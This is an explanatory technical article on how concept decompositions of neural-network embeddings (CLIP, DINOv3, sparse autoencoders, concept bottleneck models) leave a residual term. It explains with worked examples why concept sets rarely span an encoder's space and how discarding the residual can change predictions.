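# Residual terms in concept decompositions of encoder features, and what is lost when they are discarded

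## Encoders, concept vectors and the term left over

A concept decomposition describes what a neural network has computed about an input in terms that a person can read. The network turns the input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers. Researchers rewrite that list as a weighted sum of directions with names like "striped" or "four-legged", where each weight shows how strongly that concept is present. The sum rarely matches the original list exactly, and the difference is the residual, which has no name attached. Discarding the residual loses any information it carried, which may affect the model's predictions. If the model keeps the residual, the named concepts only partly explain those predictions.

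### From a photograph to a prediction

An encoder is a trained network that maps an input to a vector, called the input's embedding. For example, DINOv3-7B, an image encoder from 2025, turns a photograph of a zebra into 4,096 numbers. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) gives this count for chest X-rays. Below, x is the embedding and d is the number of entries in it, so d = 4,096 in this example.

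The model's last layer, called the head, makes the prediction and is usually linear. For each possible class, a linear head multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The class with the highest total is the prediction. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), a single linear layer maps the embedding to 1,000 classes, and training changes only that layer, not the encoder. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, such a head would have about 4.1 million weights. Linear heads can work very well. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 92.4% accuracy for one on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

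Nobody can read those weights. For example, a large weight on position 2,713 of the embedding doesn't explain why something was called a zebra. Studying the positions one at a time doesn't help much either, because single units in a network often respond to several different things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem at length. Concept methods therefore look for directions, each of which is a particular mix of all d positions.

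### Where concept vectors come from

A concept vector is a direction in embedding space tied to a human-readable concept. One way to find it is from examples. For "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, ran both through the network, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups of vectors apart. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points toward the striped examples. Some of their experiments used only 30 images per concept. As a check, they sorted pictures by how closely each one's vector lined up with a given concept vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest.

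The main weakness of this method is that it always returns a vector, even for two sets of random images, because they also have a boundary between them and that boundary has a normal. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and keeping only concepts whose measured effect on the prediction stayed consistent. Even for a sound concept, the vector is not unique. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that it depends on which random examples the analyst draws and on chance in the classifier's training.

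A second source of concept vectors is language. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million captioned pictures. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each picture and its own caption, and lowered it between that picture and the other 32,767 captions in its batch. Both encoders therefore place their outputs in one shared space, so the text embedding of "stripes" can serve as a concept vector for photographs without any labeled images.

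CLIP's text encoder can turn any phrase into a concept vector, so very large concept sets are easy to build. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of captions. But the quality of each vector depends on how well CLIP represents the phrase. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) found CLIP less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue whitish veil", a visual sign of melanoma.

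Directions can also come from the embeddings themselves, without labels or phrases. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each embedding from a few of them. In the notation of Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, it works in two steps:

z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b))

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

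The first line computes a list of scores z, usually much longer than x. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining score by its own learned direction, a row of W_dec, and adds the results to a constant vector b, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the gap between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number or size of the active scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a penalty of this type, and some later designs simply keep the K largest scores. (The first half of an SAE also goes by the name "encoder", but it is a separate and much smaller thing than the encoder that produced x.)

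In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained an SAE with about 34 million directions on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active for any given token (a word or piece of a word). One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text.

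This approach finds directions first and names them afterwards. A person or another AI model looks at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and proposes a label. Klotz and colleagues stress that the directions are not guaranteed to match human concepts. For instance, a "striped belly" may be split between one direction for stripes and another for bellies.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that concept models trained on human labels and SAEs both learn a set of directions and weights on them, but select the directions differently. When people choose the concepts, they know the names in advance, but the encoder may barely represent some of those concepts. An SAE's directions fit the encoder because they are learned from its features, but it is less certain what each direction should be called.

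### The decomposition

With a set of concept vectors c₁ to cₘ in hand, one can write the embedding as

x = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ + e

The vectors c₁ to cₘ form the concept set. Each weight w is a concept score, which measures how strongly one concept is present in the input. The weighted sum without its last term is the reconstruction, x̂, and the last term, e = x − x̂, is the residual. For an SAE, the reconstruction also includes the constant b. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) write image embeddings in exactly this form in *Concepts from Representations*, using CLIP text embeddings as the concept vectors.

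For example, let d = 3, and suppose that "striped" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "four-legged" has (0.6, 0.8, 0). An image has the embedding x = (2, 1, 0.5). The closest combination of the two concept vectors is 1.25 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2, 1, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0.5). No choice of scores would reduce the residual, because both concept vectors are zero in the third position.

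The two vectors in the example overlap, as real ones often do. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to give vectors far from perpendicular. Another common way to compute scores is to project x onto each concept vector separately. In the example, both projections are 2, while both reconstruction weights are 1.25, because each projection counts the part that the two concepts share. Adding 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (3.2, 1.6, 0), which overshoots x. Projections and reconstruction weights agree only when the concept vectors are perpendicular, so the two methods can give the same image different scores for the same concepts.

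The residual also depends on the rules for choosing the weights. Gong and colleagues allow only a few non-zero weights per image, so that a person can understand the explanation, and find them with a procedure that adds one concept at a time. Bhalla and colleagues also forbid negative weights because they consider "minus tiger" meaningless. Each restriction makes the weights easier to interpret, but can increase the smallest achievable residual and never reduces it.

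Shi and colleagues describe the residual, e, as "unmodeled structure or noise", and the equation alone is not enough to distinguish the two. The residual is not always small. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's internal vectors, so e could account for up to 35%. The word "residual" can cause confusion because a transformer's "residual stream" and "residual connections" are parts of the network itself and exist regardless of any decomposition.

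### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes its prediction using only concept scores. Models of this type existed by 2009 but lost ground to ordinary neural networks, which were more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model computes f(g(input)), where g maps the input to concept scores and f maps the scores to a prediction. To build one from an ordinary network, they resized one layer to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match human labels for its concept.

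"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested models that first score concepts and then predict a label from those scores. For knee X-rays, the model scored ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used the scores to grade the severity of arthritis. For the bird photographs in CUB, it scored 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and used the scores to name the species. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441, on a 0 to 3 grading scale). On the birds, the bottleneck models did somewhat worse, misidentifying 20% to 24% depending on the training method, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

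A CBM is attractive because people can read and correct its concept scores. If the model grades an X-ray as severe, a radiologist can check the scores and see that a bone spur contributed. If the spur is actually an image artifact, the radiologist can overwrite its score and have f compute a new grade. Correcting a concept score by hand to see or change the model's prediction is called an intervention. When Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by filling in true values, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

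Interventions do not always improve predictions. One X-ray model, trained with too little emphasis on the concept labels, got slightly worse when given the correct concept values, because its own scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. The researchers acknowledge that the gains on birds are optimistic estimates, because they gave every bird of a species the same concept labels and assumed that human experts make no mistakes.

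The practical obstacle is that a CBM of this type needs concept labels for its training images. The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoids this by building on a trained encoder, which it leaves unchanged. Each concept vector comes either from a linear classifier trained on 50 pairs of images or from CLIP's text encoder. The model projects the embedding onto these vectors to get concept scores, and a linear head, trained to use few concepts per class, turns the scores into a prediction. With eight concepts, such a model detected malignant skin lesions nearly as well as the original network (0.947 against 0.963, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

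Because the head's weights now attach to named concepts, a person can also edit them, which changes the model's behavior on every input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with training sets that contained a misleading pattern. In one, every picture of a table also had a dog, while the test pictures of tables had none. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to compensate. Across ten such cases, average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0%, with no new data and no retraining. Retraining on pictures from the test setting reached 85.9%, so the edit achieved almost half of the gain from retraining.

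### Three things to do with the residual

Both kinds of CBM can discard e without computing it. In a post-hoc CBM, any part of the embedding perpendicular to all the concept vectors has no effect on the scores, so it cannot affect the prediction. In the three-number example, changing the third number from 0.5 to 50 would leave the scores the same. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem concept incompleteness, meaning that the chosen concepts miss information the task needs.

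The simplest response is to accept the loss. Gong and colleagues compute the residual explicitly, discard it and train a linear head on the reconstruction. Every prediction then breaks down into contributions from named concepts plus a constant. They limit the loss by choosing concepts beforehand that bring the reconstruction as close to the embedding as possible.

A model can also keep the residual information by giving it a separate path to the output. After training a post-hoc CBM, Yuksekgonul and colleagues optionally add a second linear predictor and sum the two outputs. This "residual predictor" takes the whole embedding x as input, rather than the residual e, so it can also use the named concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call any such path a sidechannel. It can close the accuracy gap with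 an ordinary network, but in the extreme case the model could predict from the sidechannel alone. Koh and colleagues noted a related problem in 2020, which is that the other path may still rely on the old value of a concept score after someone corrects it.

The remaining option is to treat the residual as a sign of missing concepts and look for them, as the incremental residual CBM (Res-CBM) of 2024 does. According to Marcou and colleagues, the method adds new directions to capture the missing information, then tries to match them to further concepts that people can understand. Any direction without a match is still unnamed, and the model's builder must again choose whether to drop it or keep it.

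## Why a set of concepts rarely spans an encoder's representation

A concept set spans an embedding space if weighted sums of its vectors can reach every point in that space. Most concept sets do not, or are used under rules that limit which sums are allowed. For example, suppose an image has the embedding x = (2, 1.5, 1), and the concepts are again "striped", c₁ = (1, 0, 0), and "four-legged", c₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

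Least squares, the method that finds the weights with the smallest residual, gives weights of 0.875 for "striped" and 1.875 for "four-legged". The reconstruction is (2, 1.5, 0) and the residual is (0, 0, 1). The squared length of x is 2² + 1.5² + 1² = 7.25 and the squared length of the residual is 1, so the two concepts do not account for 13.8% of the squared length of x.

As in the earlier example, these weights differ from the plain dot products of x with the concept vectors, here 2 and 2.4, because the two vectors overlap. Their own dot product is 0.6, which gives:

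x·c₁ = w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.875 + 1.125 = 2

x·c₂ = 0.6w₁ + w₂ = 0.525 + 1.875 = 2.4

Least squares solves this pair of equations for w₁ and w₂.

### Too few independent directions

A set of m concept vectors spans at most m dimensions, and any part of an embedding perpendicular to all of them stays in the residual. For example, vectors for the 112 bird attributes in CUB would span at most 112 of the 4,096 dimensions of a DINOv3-7B embedding.

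The loss is usually smaller than such a count suggests, because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. For any number k, singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the k directions that leave the smallest total squared residual over a dataset, so no set of k named concepts can leave a smaller one. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from these directions and rotates them so that each image scores highly on only a few, which makes them easier to name. Rotating them within the same subspace doesn't change the residual. The paper's reconstructions of CLIP embeddings came steadily closer to the originals as k increased.

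Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for concept sets that someone fixes in advance. Suppose that every embedding is an exact sum of k true concept vectors. Then, over the whole dataset,

size of the residual ≥ σ × δ

Here δ is the distance between the true concept vectors and the nearest vectors in the span of the fixed set. The factor σ measures how strongly the weakest independent pattern in the true scores appears in the data. Zhao and colleagues present the bound as a risk for SpLiCE, whose concepts are common words and phrases, but the bound is positive only if a true concept vector lies outside the span of the fixed set. SpLiCE has 15,000 vectors in a 512-dimensional space. If they span it, δ is zero and SpLiCE's residual must have other causes.

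A long list can still contain few independent directions, because many of its concepts may be near-duplicates. Suppose we add "stripy" to the example, with the vector (0.99, 0, 0.14). The three vectors now span all three dimensions, and least squares rebuilds x exactly, but it gives "striped" a weight of −6.2 and "stripy" a weight of 7.1, which makes no sense as a description of a picture. If the weights can't be negative, the new concept only reduces the missing share from 13.8% to 10.3%. Bhalla and colleagues avoid some of this redundancy in SpLiCE by pruning the list until no two concepts have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

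Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn redundant directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined an SAE trained on DINOv2, an earlier image encoder in the DINO family. The SAE had more directions than the embedding has dimensions, but many of them formed tight clusters, and the full set was concentrated in a much smaller subspace, possibly because the embeddings vary mostly within that subspace and training therefore places more directions there. In that case, the embeddings would vary little along the neglected dimensions, although those dimensions may still matter for a particular task.

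### Limits on the weights

A concept set that spans the whole space still leaves a residual if each explanation may use only a few concepts. Suppose the limit in the example is one. The squared length explained by a single unit vector is the square of its dot product with the image's feature vector, which is 4 for "striped" and 5.76 for "four-legged". The best choice is therefore "four-legged" with a weight of 2.4, which leaves 20.6% of the squared length unexplained. Its weight was 1.875 when "striped" was also available, and it is higher now because "four-legged" also accounts for some of the stripes.

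With thousands of concepts, nobody can check every combination. Methods that add one concept at a time, such as orthogonal matching pursuit, may miss the best combination and leave a somewhat larger residual than necessary.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings from six models that, like CLIP, place images and text in one space. Each SAE had eight times as many directions as the embedding has dimensions, but used only about 20 per input. The residual contained between 12% and 26% of the variance. On artificial embeddings built from exactly 20 directions each, the same kind of SAE left 1% or less. This suggests that real embeddings are not simply sums of 20 directions, although the artificial data may also have been easier in other ways.

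A longer concept list doesn't raise the limit on how many concepts an explanation can use, because that limit is meant to keep the explanation understandable. Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

Many methods also forbid negative weights, which restricts the weighted sums of "striped" and "four-legged" from a whole plane to the wedge between the two vectors. This wedge is 53 degrees wide and contains about 15% of the directions in the plane. An embedding outside the wedge leaves a residual even if it lies in the plane. For instance, unconstrained least squares reconstructs (0.5, 1.5, 0) exactly, but only with a weight of −0.625 for "striped". If that weight has to be at least zero, the best reconstruction misses 10% of the squared length.

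In more dimensions, the wedge becomes a cone. Rocchi and colleagues define the concept cone of a set as all the sums of its vectors with weights of zero or more. They point out that concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and SAEs both have such a cone, because both usually produce non-negative scores. In this account, either method effectively projects an embedding onto its cone, and whatever lies outside becomes the residual. (An SAE computes its scores in a single step, so its reconstruction is a point in the cone but not always the nearest one.)

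Vectors combined with non-negative weights can cover all d dimensions only if there are at least d + 1 of them and they surround the origin. An SAE can partly make up for the lack of negative weights by learning two opposite directions, which together work like one direction with positive and negative weights. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found a small number of such pairs in DINOv2, including one for white shirts and black shirts. Word lists don't provide such pairs, since Bhalla and colleagues found that antonyms are not opposite vectors in CLIP. Still, excluding negative weights seems to do SpLiCE little harm. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed them, its reconstructions improved only marginally, and the chosen concepts matched human captions less well.

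A wide cone is not always desirable either. Rocchi and colleagues measured how much of the squared length of a CBM's concept vectors an SAE could rebuild with a sparse, non-negative sum, a share they call coverage. For one image encoder on ImageNet, a trained SAE had a coverage of 1%, while an SAE with random weights had 91%. Yet the trained SAE's scores explained 76% of the variance in the CBM's scores, compared with 20% for the random SAE's. The researchers attribute the random cone's high coverage to its lack of learned structure.

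### The modality gap

A further problem with concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder is that CLIP's training places images and captions in different regions of the space they share. *Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) describes this separation, called the modality gap, where a modality is a type of data, such as images or text. Bhalla and colleagues observed the gap in cosine similarities, which tend to be positive between two images or two captions but closer to zero between an image and a caption.

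The gap matters for decomposition because text vectors share a common component, roughly their average, that image embeddings lack. A sum of text vectors with non-negative weights can't cancel this component or supply the one that images share. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept vector from each concept vector. It then decomposes what is left of the image embedding and adds the image average back. Without this step, the reconstructions were less accurate, classification got worse, and the chosen concepts matched human captions less closely.

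Explanations for the gap differ. Liang and colleagues attribute it partly to untrained networks placing their outputs in narrow, separate cones, which training then fails to bring together. Embedding size seems to matter little. When they trained four models with between 64 and 512 dimensions, the distance between the two groups stayed between 0.34 and 0.35.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, show that a gap can also appear without separate starting points. They gave two encoders identical initial weights and trained both on images of handwritten digits, so that neither the networks nor the type of data differed. The two groups of embeddings still separated almost immediately. The researchers blame the training formula. For each image i, CLIP's training tries to increase

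P = exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ/τ)

where aᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. Subtracting the same amount from every similarity leaves P unchanged, so the formula gives no direct reason to bring the two groups together. Mager and colleagues argue that it actively drives them apart at low temperatures, and CLIP's temperature falls to 0.01 during training. Their alternative formula also compares items within the same modality. It reduced the gap without hurting retrieval, but it requires further training of the encoders and so doesn't help someone who wants to explain a model as it is.

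Dhimoïla and colleagues found that subtracting averages removes only part of the gap between image and caption embeddings, which remain clearly separate. They traced the remaining difference to directions that respond to only one modality, such as one for badly cropped images. When they removed those directions, the two groups merged and the models could still match images to captions about as well as before. According to *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025), most of the directions that SAEs learn from these models respond mainly to images or mainly to text. A text vector is unlikely to match a direction that responds only to images well.

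Even when images and text share a concept, their embeddings may represent it in different directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings and compared the directions they found for 65 everyday object categories. The image and text directions for the same object had an average cosine distance of 0.511, where 0 would mean identical directions. At that distance, the text direction accounts for only about 24% of the squared length of the image direction. Distances were smaller between SAEs trained on the same modality, so chance differences in training do not explain the whole mismatch. Other text vectors can fill in some of what is missing, but the decomposition then needs words besides "dog" to represent an image of a dog.

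*Mind the Gap* (2025), a later paper with the same short title, reports that text features generally do not span the whole space of image features. Closing the gap between the average image and text features doesn't reliably improve a model's performance. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that performance rises and falls irregularly as the two averages move closer together. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) examines whether reducing the gap also changes how often CLIP predicts each class.

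### Features without a name

Encoders also represent things that are missing from the concept list. Bhalla and colleagues set out conditions under which a few words would describe a CLIP embedding exactly. One condition is that CLIP ignores details such as lighting and camera orientation, and they believe that real embeddings violate it. Reconstructions from their method, SpLiCE, were often no closer to the original embeddings in cosine similarity than reconstructions from 15,000 random vectors, but they were much better for classifying images. They conclude that SpLiCE captures the meaning of an image and misses mainly "non-semantic" content.

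This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A low cosine similarity shows that something is missing but not what, and good classification shows only that the missing part was not needed for those classes. Semantic and non-semantic content are also hard to separate, because some properties of the camera work have names. For example, SpLiCE described one photograph as a "macro shot" and another as black and white.

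Other features can be named, but few people would think to include them in a set of concepts. DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and computes a vector for each, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* found directions that encode a patch's position in the image. Someone who writes a list of bird attributes is unlikely to add "near the left edge". CBMs that learn from human labels also lack concepts for anything the annotators did not record.

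Some of the residual may be noise that corresponds to no concept. To tell structure from noise, Zhao and colleagues rotate each embedding at random, which preserves its length but destroys any directions the embeddings share, and then compare the rotated data with the original. CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs were clearly different from their rotated copies, while embeddings of images made of random pixels were not (p = 0.62 and 0.81 in two versions of the test). They tested whole embeddings, but one could also apply the test to residuals.

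### Structure that is not a sum of directions

Even a complete list of concepts would leave a residual if the encoder doesn't combine concepts by adding them. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by placing two images on one blank canvas and finding the weighted sum of their separate embeddings that came closest to the canvas embedding. The best weights were nearly equal (0.48 and 0.45 for ImageNet photographs), which they take as preliminary evidence that CLIP adds concepts together. But the cosine similarity between the best sum and the canvas embedding was only 0.76, so about 42% of the canvas embedding's squared length lay outside the span of the two image embeddings. Some of this probably comes from the blank space and the smaller size of the images. For two texts joined end to end, the share outside the span was about 23%.

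Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (*Similarity Is Not Logic*, 2026) tested words such as "not", "and", "or" and "nor" in CLIP's text encoder. For a phrase like "a cat and a dog", they projected its embedding onto the span of the embeddings of "a cat" and "a dog" and kept the residual. The two concepts had almost equal weights whether the phrase used "and", "or" or "neither … nor", so the part within the span works like an average of the evidence for each object. Information about the logical word would have to be in the residual.

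To look for it, they ranked photographs by their dot product with the residual alone. They then calculated how often a photograph that fit the phrase ranked above one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. For "not" and "neither … nor", they also compared the results with those of 1,000 random directions per concept:

| Phrase | Tested on | Residual's score | Random directions | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
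| "not" | 77 objects | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| "neither … nor" | 200 pairs of objects | 0.18 | 0.50 | −3.3 |

The z column gives the distance from the random average in standard deviations. The result for "not" is weak, since researchers usually look for a z of about 2 or more. About one random direction in five did at least as well, and using "no" instead of "not a" reduced the score to 0.53. The result for "neither … nor" is much stronger, but in the wrong direction. Its residual ranks photographs that contain the objects above those that don't, apparently because it encodes that the objects are prominent. The residuals for "and" and "or" scored above chance.

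Two other checks suggest that the residual for "not" is more than noise. The residuals for different objects pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65, compared with about zero for random vectors. When Alshehri and colleagues swapped the residuals between objects, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.51. The drop also means one concept vector for "not" would probably not be enough, because the useful part of the residual differs from object to object.

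These scores measure the residual's direction, not its size. They also found that adding "not" moves an embedding by 31% of its length, which gives a rough size for that word's residual. If the embedding's length stays the same, about 9% of its squared length lies outside the direction of the original phrase.

Concepts that vary continuously cause a different problem. If an encoder represents an object's angle as a point on a circle, no single direction can represent the angle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how SAEs may instead cover such curved shapes, called manifolds, with many directions that each respond to a small part. On a circle, eight evenly spaced directions with one active at a time would leave an average of 5% of the representation's squared length in the residual, and 16 would leave 1.3%. Adding directions shrinks the residual further,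 but no finite number removes it, and each direction represents only a narrow range of angles.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes a more general alternative for DINOv2, in which an embedding is a sum of points from several bounded regions and each point is a weighted average of landmarks in its region. For a rabbit, one region might contain kinds of animals, another positions in the image and a third distances from the camera. The proposal is based on how transformers work: each attention head computes a weighted average, and the network adds the results from different heads. It is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a list of all the landmarks could rebuild every embedding with non-negative weights, though this would often take more landmarks at once than a limit on the number of concepts allows. SAE errors in language models also seem to be partly nonlinear, as a later section explains.

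### What more concepts can cure

Additional concepts help most when the missing information lies in a direction that the current ones don't cover. In the example at the start of this section, a third concept with the vector (0, 0, 1) would remove the whole residual. SpLiCE's vocabulary had gaps because many ImageNet classes are animals whose names, such as "red-breasted merganser", don't fit into one or two common words. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to it, classification improved significantly.

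Once a set of concepts spans the space, adding more helps only by letting short, non-negative sums approximate embeddings more closely. These gains level off. In experiments by Rocchi and colleagues, coverage rose until the SAE had about twice as many directions as the embedding has dimensions, and larger SAEs added little.

Adding words doesn't close the modality gap, because each new text vector has the same offset as the others. It is also an impractical way to capture logic. The 79 object categories that Alshehri and colleagues combined make 3,081 pairs, and a separate vector for each combination of pair and logical word would soon make the list longer than SpLiCE's.

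Looser limits on the weights also shrink the residual. Rocchi and colleagues found that allowing more active directions per input increased coverage but made individual SAE directions less similar to the concept vectors a CBM had learned from human labels.

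## How removing the residual changes a prediction, and how the loss is measured

Discarding the residual can change a prediction only if the head gives weight to something the residual contains. For a linear head, simple algebra shows exactly when this happens.

### Splitting a logit

Let u be the head's weight vector for one class and b its constant. The total for that class, called its logit, is u·x + b. Replacing x with its weighted sum of concept vectors plus the residual e gives

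logit = w₁(u·c₁) + w₂(u·c₂) + … + wₘ(u·cₘ) + b + u·e

Each concept adds its score times the dot product of its vector with the class weights u, and the residual e adds u·e. Discarding the residual removes u·e and leaves the other terms unchanged.

Only the gaps between logits matter for the prediction. For two classes, let v be the difference between their weight vectors and b the difference between their constants. The gap, or margin, is

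margin = (v·x̂ + b) + v·e

The model predicts the first class if the margin is positive. Without the residual, only the part in brackets remains, so the prediction changes when v·e has the opposite sign to that part and a larger absolute value. With more than two classes, the prediction stays the same only if the originally predicted class still scores higher than every other class.

In the previous section's example, the concepts "striped" and "four-legged" rebuilt x = (2, 1.5, 1) as (2, 1.5, 0) and left a residual of (0, 0, 1). Suppose the two classes are "zebra" and "tiger", their constants are equal, and the unnamed third number tracks how orange the animal is. If v = (0.5, 0, −2), the margins are:

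with the residual: 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1.5 − 2 × 1 = −1 (tiger)

without it: 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1.5 − 2 × 0 = +1 (zebra)

"Striped" contributes 0.44 to the margin, "four-legged" contributes 0.56 and the residual contributes −2. Removing the residual, which accounts for 13.8% of the embedding's squared length, flips the predicted class. But if the head compares "zebra" with "snake" and v = (0.5, 0.4, 0), the margin is 1.6 with or without the residual, because v gives no weight to the third number.

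The residual's length limits how much removing it can change the prediction. The size of v·e is at most the length of v times the length of e, so a residual shorter than the remaining margin divided by the length of v can't flip the class. For zebra against tiger, this safe length is 1/2.06 = 0.49, and the actual residual has length 1. For zebra against snake, the safe length is 1.6/0.64 = 2.5, so a residual of length 1 can't flip the class, whatever its direction.

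The split holds for any reconstruction, including one that uses few concepts. With a limit of one concept, the best reconstruction is 2.4 times "four-legged", or (1.44, 1.92, 0). The margin of zebra over snake then drops from 1.6 to 1.49, even though this comparison only uses directions that the two concepts span. It drops because the limit leaves some of the information about stripes in the residual.

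Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, applied this kind of split to image classifiers. They treated each concept as a group of directions and collected everything perpendicular to all the concepts in one extra term. For a photograph of a police van, two concepts related to the van's windows and painted markings supplied most of the "police van" logit. The extra term, which mainly covered the background, was the only one that lowered it. Removing that term would therefore have raised the logit, although the effect on the prediction would also depend on the other classes.

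If nonlinear layers follow the embedding, the contributions are no longer additive. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that such layers can turn a small reconstruction error into a large difference in the output.

### Frozen and retrained heads

Anyone who replaces embeddings with reconstructions can either freeze the head, keeping the weights it learned from the full embeddings, or retrain it. Retraining can use the reconstructions or the concept scores directly, as in a post-hoc CBM.

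Retraining can recover information only if it correlates with the concepts. Suppose every embedding has the form (p, q, r), and the two concepts rebuild it as (p, q, 0). The original margin of zebra over tiger is 0.5p − 2r. Two cases show the difference:

- **The third number is always half the first.** The original margin is then 0.5p − 2(0.5p) = −0.5p. A retrained head can give p a weight of −0.5 and match the original on every image. The frozen head computes +0.5p, which has the wrong sign every time.
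- **The third number varies independently of the other two, around an average of zero.** No weights on p and q can replace it. The best margin available is 0.5p, which is what the frozen head already computes.

In general, the best estimate of the original margin from the scores is v·x̂ + b plus the average value of v·e among images with those scores. A linear head can use only linear correlations to estimate that average, while a more flexible head could also use other statistical patterns.

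A recovered prediction is only as reliable as the correlation it depends on. In the first case, an image of a striped animal that isn't orange has the embedding (2, 1.5, 0) and an original margin of +1. The retrained head gives this image a margin of −1 because it has learned to treat stripes as a sign of orange. Its weights also describe the original model poorly, since stripes counted in favor of zebra in that model.

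CLIP can classify images without a trained head. It compares an image's embedding with the text embeddings of phrases such as "A photo of a zebra" and picks the closest. These text embeddings act as a fixed classifier, so they can test a reconstruction directly. Bhalla and colleagues ran this test with SpLiCE on photographs of faces. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 91% on the original embeddings to 88% on the reconstructions, and accuracy at classifying gender fell from 98% to 97%. Gong and colleagues also report that their reconstructions, without retraining, give average accuracy close to CLIP's.

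Retraining isn't always better. A linear head that Bhalla and colleagues trained on the SpLiCE representation also reached 88% for glasses, but only 89% for gender. The concept scores determine the reconstruction, so a head trained on them should be able to come close to the frozen head's accuracy. The lower figure for gender is probably due to how the head was trained rather than to missing information.

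### Measuring the size of the residual

The simplest measures compare the reconstruction with the original embedding. Unexplained variance does this for a whole dataset:

unexplained variance = Σ|x − x̂|² / Σ|x − x̄|²

Here x̄ is the average embedding, and both sums run over all inputs. Other measures are computed for one embedding at a time. *SCoCCA* (2026), which presents a concept decomposition for CLIP, reports the cosine similarity between x and x̂ and a relative error that scales the gap between them.

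These measures can give very different numbers for the same residual. In the example, the residual has 37% of the embedding's length and 13.8% of its squared length, and the cosine similarity is 0.93. Unexplained variance can give yet another number because it measures embeddings from their average. A few directions with very large variance can also dominate it (discussed in a later section).

None of these formulas includes the head's weights, so none measures whether a residual matters to the prediction. Principal component analysis finds the directions that leave the smallest total squared residual. Yeh and colleagues proved that these directions are also best for a version of their own prediction measure, but only under conditions they call "extremely stringent". For instance, the rest of the network must preserve distances, and the original model must predict every label perfectly. The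 zebra–tiger comparison doesn't preserve distances, because it doubles differences in the third number and ignores the second.

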